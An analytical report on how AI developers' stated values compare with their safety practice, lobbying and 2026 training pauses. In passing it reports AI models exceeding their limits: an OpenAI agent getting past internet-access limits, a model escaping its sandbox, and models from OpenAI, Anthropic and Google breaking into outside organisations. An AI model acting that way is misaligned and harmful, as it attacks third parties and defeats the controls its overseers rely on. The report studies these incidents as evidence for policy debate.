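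Meta had already moved away from its 2024 position. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence team, but did not release the weights. The Decoder called this a sharp break with the company's past. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. On the day of his August essay, Zuckerberg published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised larger ones.

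Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced the company's most capable models in October, and Meta offered Muse Wonder through its own service. It then published the weights of a less advanced model, Muse Spark Open. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance.

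Zuckerberg can defend this as consistent, because he now promises everyone *access* to superintelligence, which Meta can provide through a free app. But Meta can change or withdraw an app, unlike weights that people have already downloaded. The 2024 letter offered developers independence from any one company, including Meta. Under the 2026 version, billions of people would depend on Meta for the agent that is supposed to give them power. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users tell their agents. But in August, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode.

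### xAI and the curious machine

In an April 2023 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Musk accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct and proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as an alternative. He launched xAI that July with the aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. The company became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, in 2026, and some outlets now call it SpaceXAI.

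Musk also sees this as a safety plan. He argues that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to keep the interesting things in it, and that a world with people is more interesting than one without them. He often contrasts it with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew. In his reading, HAL's makers ordered it to take the astronauts to their destination and to conceal the purpose of the trip, and it killed them because delivering them dead would obey both orders. He concludes that forcing an AI to lie is dangerous.

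The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days of the launch that an AI could find people interesting without treating them well. Biologists find mice interesting, but they breed them in cages and dissect them. A curious AI might also learn most of what it wanted from a few thousand people, or find a more interesting use for the Earth's matter. Even if curiosity were a safe goal, xAI would need a reliable way to give a model that goal and no other, which is the alignment problem every developer faces.

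The part about lying is more convincing. People can supervise a truthful system more easily than a deceptive one, whatever its other goals, and Anthropic also trains its models to be honest. But a company that promises truth has to decide what its model should treat as true. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and then published the instructions, which at least lets outsiders see some of what the company tells the chatbot. Two months later users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

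Musk's view of the risk would put him near the safety-focused end of the line. He signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause the same month he incorporated xAI, and in 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. His reason for building AI anyway resembles Anthropic's, in that he distrusts the people who would otherwise lead. He gave a more personal reason at the launch of Grok 4, when he said that AI would probably turn out well and that, even if it did not, he would like to be alive to see it.

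### Mistral and European independence

Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. That September they released their first model for download under a licence that permits almost any use. The company says it wants to put frontier AI in everyone's hands, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismisses the industry's larger hopes and fears. He told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI.

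Mensch worries about Europe's dependence on American AI. If European hospitals and armies rely on a model in an American data centre, the supplier can raise the price or change how the model behaves, and the American government can cut off access. He also thinks that models reflect the values of the people who build them, and that French and American values differ. Open weights address the dependence, since a hospital can run the model on its own machines.

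Openness and European sovereignty are separate aims, however. A French hospital that downloads a Chinese model is as safe from being cut off as one that downloads a European model, but Europe gains no ability to build the next one. A closed European model would give Europe that ability without giving customers much control. Mistral itself has at times kept its models closed, as in 2024, when it kept the weights of its first large model private and sold access through Microsoft. More recently it has gone back to open weights for its top models, and TechCentral.ie describes its trillion-parameter Large 4 as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open weights.

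During the debate over the European Union's AI Act, Mensch argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying models. An accelerationist could agree with him, and so could someone who thinks that today's models are ordinary software and that superintelligence is a distraction.

### What DeepSeek can say

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the research himself. In two interviews with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, he said that curiosity about the limits of AI drove the company and that its goal was AGI. He also hypothesized that human thought might essentially be language, in which case AGI could emerge from language models.

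In the second interview, Liang said that China could not follow others forever and had to contribute original research, which he gave as a reason for openness. He argued that a closed model protects a company only briefly because rivals catch up, while publishing earns a team respect and attracts talented people. He said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. In January 2025, the company released its reasoning model R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter or sell it.

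China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. DeepSeek's chatbot accordingly avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. This control is weaker abroad because DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and the American company Perplexity soon published a version that it had retrained to answer such questions.

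The rules leave Chinese companies free to talk about AGI or the dangers of AI. DeepSeek and 16 others signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. A year later one of DeepSeek's senior researchers, Chen Deli, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, because AI might eventually take most jobs.

Politics limits what a company can say about the state. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese regulators in October 2020, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, within two weeks. After that, a Chinese developer would take a great risk by warning of government tyranny, as Zuckerberg does in his essay, or by refusing to work on weapons, as Google once did. DeepSeek's silence on such questions is therefore weak evidence of what Liang believes.

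### The July letter

The dispute of July 2026 began when Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, published the open weights of Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American systems. Reports followed that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Jensen Huang promoted in his first post on X. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen's firm. Mistral also signed, although it is French and the letter calls for the United States to extend its technological lead.

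The signatories concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They argue that closed models also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to fund shared resources for researchers, and to treat distillation as a legitimate technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

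Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. That was true only in a narrow sense, since Meta had kept Muse Spark closed and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. It soon stopped being true even in that sense, because a later version of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

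Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he denied that it had ever asked for one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on Chinese open weights would not stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also argued that a ban would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because it would restrict American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

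He proposed three measures instead: tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but rejected its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years.

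The attack on Hugging Face that month gave both sides an example. OpenAI's closed models carried it out, and according to Business Standard, Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed ones restrict cybersecurity work. This supports the signatories' case on software, where an engineer can often repair a flaw within days, but not on biology, where nobody can vaccinate everyone overnight. Amodei's suggestion that developers test each dangerous ability before release accounts for this difference better than a general rule for or against open weights.

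The next day, the Wall Street Journal published Zuckerberg's article, and employees of frontier companies released a petition for tools to slow AI. In mid-August, Amodei returned to the subject on X. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the choice between regulation and wide distribution of AI a false one.

### Why opponents signed the same letter

Signing the letter commits a company to very little. No signatory has to publish a model, and OpenAI and Google went on selling closed ones. A signatory can also support strict rules for the most capable systems, since the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions. Ten days earlier, Demis Hassabis had proposed that an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, should test frontier models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to be on both sides. OpenAI backed the letter while he discussed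 with the White House how the government could slow AI in an emergency.

The signatories also stood to gain in different ways. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies can charge for running open models, and software firms want a cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral and Meta publish open models themselves. A ban on Chinese weights threatened many of these businesses, regardless of their leaders' views on extinction risk.

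Anthropic was closer to the signatories than the lists of names suggest. Both opposed a ban and wanted targeted rules on unlawful distillation. They disagreed about who gains more from a dangerous ability once everyone has it, and about whether to test for such abilities before release. The signatories did better on testing in the short run. Business Standard reports that in August the administration told developers it would exempt open-weight models from its voluntary safety tests.

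The table lists the most direct statements by the main developers or their leaders on the five questions behind the line from safety to acceleration. Musk and Anthropic are both alarmed about AI, but xAI has published the weights of older Grok models, while Anthropic has not published Claude's.

| Developer | How large is the risk? | How fast should AI advance? | Who should build it? | Publish weights? | What should the state do? |
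|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI may be among history's most dangerous technologies (constitution, 2026) | More slowly (Amodei, September 2026) | Safety-focused developers, with democracies ahead (constitution; Amodei) | Yes, if the model lacks dangerous capabilities (Anthropic) | Test models and block dangerous ones (Amodei, June 2026) |
| OpenAI | A risk of extinction (Altman signed the 2023 statement) | Keep building, within common limits (Altman and Brockman, November 2026) | OpenAI, or others with its help (Charter) | Signed the July letter; sells closed models | Hold the tools to slow AI (Altman, in Axios) |
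| Google DeepMind | A risk of extinction (Hassabis signed the 2023 statement) | Somewhat more slowly, if all agree (Hassabis, January 2026) | Democracies should lead (Hassabis and Manyika, 2025) | Google signed the July letter; its leading models are closed | Oversee a body that tests models (Hassabis, in Axios) |
| Microsoft | Nobody can yet contain AI that keeps getting smarter (Suleyman, 2025) | No race to AGI (Suleyman, 2025) | Many developers, to keep "the frontier plural" (July letter) | Yes (July letter) | Avoid "premature restrictions" (July letter) |
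| Meta | The main danger is a single superintelligence (Meta) | Without delays of "even a month" (Meta) | Several laboratories, with agents for everyone (Meta) | Some, but generally not the most advanced (Wang, in TechCentral.ie) | Get early access without slowing releases (Meta) |
| xAI | A 10 to 20% chance of AI "going bad" (Musk) | Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause | A truth-seeking rival to OpenAI (Musk, 2023) | SpaceX signed the July letter; xAI has opened older models | Regulate safety (Musk backed SB 1047) |
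| Mistral | Mensch does not believe in AGI (2024) | No clear statement | Europe should have its own developers (Mensch) | Yes (July letter) | Regulate uses, not models (Mensch, 2023) |
| DeepSeek | A long-term threat to jobs (Chen, 2025) | No clear statement | China should do original research (Liang, 2024) | Yes (Liang, 2024) | No clear statement |

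## Do stated values predict how a company handles safety?

A company can easily say that it takes safety seriously, so such statements are weak evidence of what it will do. Anthropic, which says the most about catastrophic risk, usually scores near the top when outsiders grade safety practice, though even the top scores are low. In February 2026 it dropped its best-known safety promise. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models even though this put them at some disadvantage, which is better evidence of their values than most of what they had published.

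### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that are free to make and that nobody can enforce. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when two friends arranging to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be. But a careless AI company has a reason to mislead the public, because it wants customers, recruits and legislators to think it is careful, just as a careful company does.

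Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company would put safety ahead of profit if the two conflicted. The company then publishes a page about responsible AI. If 95% of companies that would put safety first would publish such a page, and so would 90% of those that wouldn't, your estimate should rise only to 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). If the company instead holds back a finished product, and 60% of the first group would do that but only 15% of the second, your estimate should rise to 80%.

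Holding back a product can be a costly signal, an act that reveals a company's values because it would be too expensive for a company without them. The act has to cost a careless company more than a careful one. Suppose a company can promise never to release a model that fails an outside test, a reputation for care is worth $500 million, and each withdrawn model costs $2 billion. A careful company that expects one model in ten to fail would lose $200 million per model on average, so it gains by making the promise. A careless company that expects six in ten to fail would lose $1.2 billion per model on average, so it should refuse. The promise is a useful signal only if someone enforces it, since otherwise the careless company can make it too and ignore a bad result.

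Safetywashing is the practice of presenting something as a contribution to safety when it does little to reduce danger or mainly serves another purpose. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer could report progress on safety after only building a bigger model. A company can also safetywash without lying, for example by describing a delay that it needed anyway as caution.

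### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey. Six academics and one campaigner graded each company from A to F in every domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades.

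| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F | D |
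| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- |

A C+ starts at 2.3 points, so OpenAI's fall to a C may reflect a very small change in its score. The top three companies' scores are much closer to each other than to the rest.

Existential safety was every company's worst category, or tied for worst. The institute writes that none exceeded a C-, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. The reviewers credited some efforts, such as Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted the industry's main research methods, which aim to reveal a model's reasoning, because detecting a dangerous plan does not prevent it.

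The institute concludes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less for safety than their rhetoric suggests. It says their leaders reassure the public while the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation contradict those reassurances. It calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice. It does not include Anthropic in this group, although the reviewers criticised the company's military work.

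The index is an imperfect test of whether companies act on their stated values, because it also scores what they say. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute itself organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. All nine companies scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, which may be because publishing a document is easier than controlling a dangerous system.

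The graders also have strong views. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. These views would distort the ranking if the reviewers favoured companies that talk about AI risk the way they do, but would matter little if they only made the grading stricter for every company. xAI's failing grade is some evidence against such favouritism, since Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 call for a pause. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers agreed.

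Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. The criticism is fair for at least one indicator, which concerns protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by someone else). A company that publishes its weights can do little to prevent that. But Mistral could still publish a full safety framework, as the institute advises. Mistral and Z.ai both promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

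### What the safety frameworks promise

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

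A framework that combined the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap between the combined best practice and the median company is widest in governance, where the scores are 75% and 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk.

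No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their word. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If every company may accept a little more risk once a rival has, the whole industry can become less careful without any company breaking its own rules.

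Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them, which isn't possible for the individual grades behind the index. But they scored what companies had written, not what the companies did, so a company could score well and still break every promise. The scores are also low partly because they compare a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents.

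California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. This makes breaking a promise more expensive, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

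From 2023 onwards, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

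A zero may mean that a company kept its security arrangements secret, possibly for good reasons, but the public can't tell that company from one that did nothing. A different company also came first in this study than in the other two. OpenAI, which justifies its work mostly by AI's benefits, did better than Anthropic at documenting that it had kept these promises.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

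In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities. The promise mattered because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic dropped it in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now expects to delay development if it is ahead of its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, but it may continue if a competitor is close behind.

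Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that researchers had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from a determined foreign state, might be beyond any single company, and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

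The measurement argument is fair, because a rule based on thresholds works badly when nobody can tell where they are. The argument about competitors is less convincing as an explanation for the change, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its whole case for existing rested on the assumption that they would keep building AI. For over two years the pledge brought the company praise and recruits while requiring it to give up little. By 2026 its models were far closer to the thresholds, so keeping the pledge meant giving up much more.

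Anthropic at least announced the change to its 2023 pledge to pause unilaterally and defended it in public. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided such pledges, which reviewers for the institute's index called a "moving goalpost". Still, anyone who had used the 2023 pledge to predict how Anthropic would behave under competition would have been wrong.

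### OpenAI and the Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm before any customer used it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

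OpenAI first treated a new model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of September 2026, Astra crossed the Critical threshold. The company announced this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

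The framework had some effect, since OpenAI classified the model against its own commercial interest, interrupted some work and withheld part of the product. But anyone who expected a "Critical" rating to keep a model off the market would have been wrong, because OpenAI only had to satisfy itself that its safeguards were good enough. The company's leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove.

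On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the limits on its internet access, which showed that the safeguards during development were too weak. In July, the institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the dangers of using models internally before doing so widely.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for the first time that year. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

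| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models nearing release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | An escape from a sandbox | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Sales of existing products |
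| OpenAI, 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The risk of unauthorised behaviour by the model | Work on later models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident | Smaller research projects; existing models stayed on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | A first step towards a limit on self-improvement | Safety research; capability research with older models |

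OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Outsiders cannot measure the harm, but the company seems to have recovered quickly. By 22 November it was publishing pretraining results for GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz notes that a still stronger internal model appears on the same graph. OpenAI may have pretrained some of these models before it paused, but either way it still had a successor to the model it had shelved after the pauses.

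Shelving GPT-6.1 was probably the clearest sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it. OpenAI gave up the extra revenue GPT-6.1 would have earned over GPT-6 until a later model replaced both. But it also avoided the lawsuits and lost customers that might have followed if the model had misbehaved in public, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

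According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. If Anthropic recovers a third of the six weeks, and the new model would earn an extra $10 billion a year, the remaining four-week delay costs about $770 million in postponed revenue. If it recovers none of the time, the cost is about $1.15 billion. For comparison, Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares.

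Some reports suggest a larger cost. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would reduce sales sooner than a delay in pretraining. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) writes that Anthropic's current models remain available.

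Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News. If each of those 100 costs the company $1 million a year, the total is $100 million a year. Anthropic loses even more by giving up what they would have built, since few people can do this work. Moving them is better evidence of Anthropic's values than its security improvements, such as training sensitive models on isolated computers, because a company that cared only about money would also want to stop rivals from stealing its models.

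The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made their work 10% faster, they do in 14 days what would have taken 12.7, a loss of about 1.3 days. If it would have doubled their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore restrains Anthropic most when self-improvement is fastest, which is sensible, but for now the company loses little time. Amodei says only that Anthropic hopes to formalise such steps over time, so the company can still drop the rule.

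These delays also came while progress was getting much faster. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved its price. But if investors reward a company for announcing a delay, even a careless company has a reason to announce one, so the delay is weaker evidence of the company's values.

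Under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the delay was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Other commenters answered that a fake pause would risk the company's reputation for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. This makes outright deception unlikely, but a delay can be both sincere and convenient. Records of how Anthropic used its computers in those weeks would help settle the question, and the outside evaluators now working inside the company could check them if Anthropic gave them access.

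Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension while a rival was catching up would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would give up more and get less credit for it.

### Did safety-focused companies act differently?

Comparing safety-focused companies with the rest mostly means comparing Anthropic with the rest, because Safe Superintelligence has no product to test and the institute did not grade it. With one company in the group, it is hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's beliefs from the effects of its leaders, customers or wealth.

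OpenAI's autumn delay came after its models had broken out, when regulators, customers and its own staff all had reasons to demand it. Anthropic says it delayed training that autumn without such a trigger. That makes its decision better evidence of its values than OpenAI's, although Anthropic had suffered incidents of its own that summer and was by then asking Congress for rules that would slow everyone down.

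The companies also differed in how they admitted their failures. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. OpenAI had admitted nine days earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. Google revealed in September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic's disclosure looks the most voluntary, though OpenAI's admission may well have prompted its review.

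OpenAI has done better on other kinds of openness. Mowshowitz records that when OpenAI published its perplexity scores, which help rivals judge its progress, Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and added that this was more than Anthropic had done. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had become one of its best-known critics.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. In June, for example, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Claude Fable 5, which had been released only days earlier. That suspension is no evidence of Anthropic's values. Its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models is stronger evidence, because the company could have agreed, and it lost a contract by refusing.

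Among the other developers, leaders' statements about danger are a poor guide to practice. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other chief executive, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Mistral, whose leaders play down the most extreme risks, did slightly worse than xAI in the institute's assessment. Meta's grade rose while Zuckerberg was arguing against even short delays to releases. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, which the company published as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

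## Do stated values match lobbying and political spending?

Companies' positions on particular bills have mostly matched their general statements about regulation. Anthropic supported state safety laws, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed some of them and asked Congress to override the rest. The pattern became less consistent in 2026. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules months after its president helped pay for a campaign against a leading supporter of regulation. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that many of its usual allies thought was too weak.

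### Positions on particular bills

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive research abroad. Newsom vetoed the bill.

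The Future of Life Institute compiled the companies' positions up to mid-2025. The table adds their later responses to New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to have safety plans for severe risks.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Welcomed it on signing | Opposed |
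| OpenAI | Opposed | Welcomed it on signing | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade groups with ties to Google opposed it | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Trade groups with ties to Meta opposed it | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No known position | No known position |

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature voted. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying if it had signed a federal safety agreement or the European Union's code of practice. This would have spared companies duplicate paperwork but also let them replace a state law with commitments California did not control.

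Much of the argument since then has been about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic lobbied against the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Google, Meta and OpenAI had told the Trump administration that they wanted one national framework because conflicting state rules would be costly. That concern is fair, but Congress had passed no such framework, so overriding the states would have left developers with very few rules.

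OpenAI's lobbying in Europe also seems inconsistent with Altman's public statements. In 2023, the year he told the Senate that he favoured regulation, the company lobbied EU officials to weaken the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Altman could reply that he wanted rules for much more powerful systems than GPT-4, though it is easier for a company to support strict rules for future models than for the one it is selling.

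On 9 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This went further than its earlier requests for a single framework. OpenAI could do this without changing its position on the states, since a national law can also override state laws. A company should accept stricter state laws on top of the federal one if it mainly wants safety, but not if it mainly wants uniformity.

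### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

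Signing the accord is weak evidence of a company's values, for the same reason that signing July's open-weights letter was. Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown and Amodei had just asked for one, yet both could accept the accord. Amodei welcomed it but still wants mandatory rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

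By then, Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

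Many safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. He compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in the summer. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his two main complaints, that Anthropic's draft made it much harder to block a model and that it set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI feared that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest test at the lowest price. But he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety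 Bill to US lawmakers*.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of such a great power. He pointed out that the draft let a judge stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which earlier proposals had not. Mowshowitz quotes the full reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and agrees that the provision on internal use is a big improvement. He objects that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds, since it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. A regulator could have cited the attack as a sign of worse to come, but would then have had to convince a judge that the worse event was imminent.

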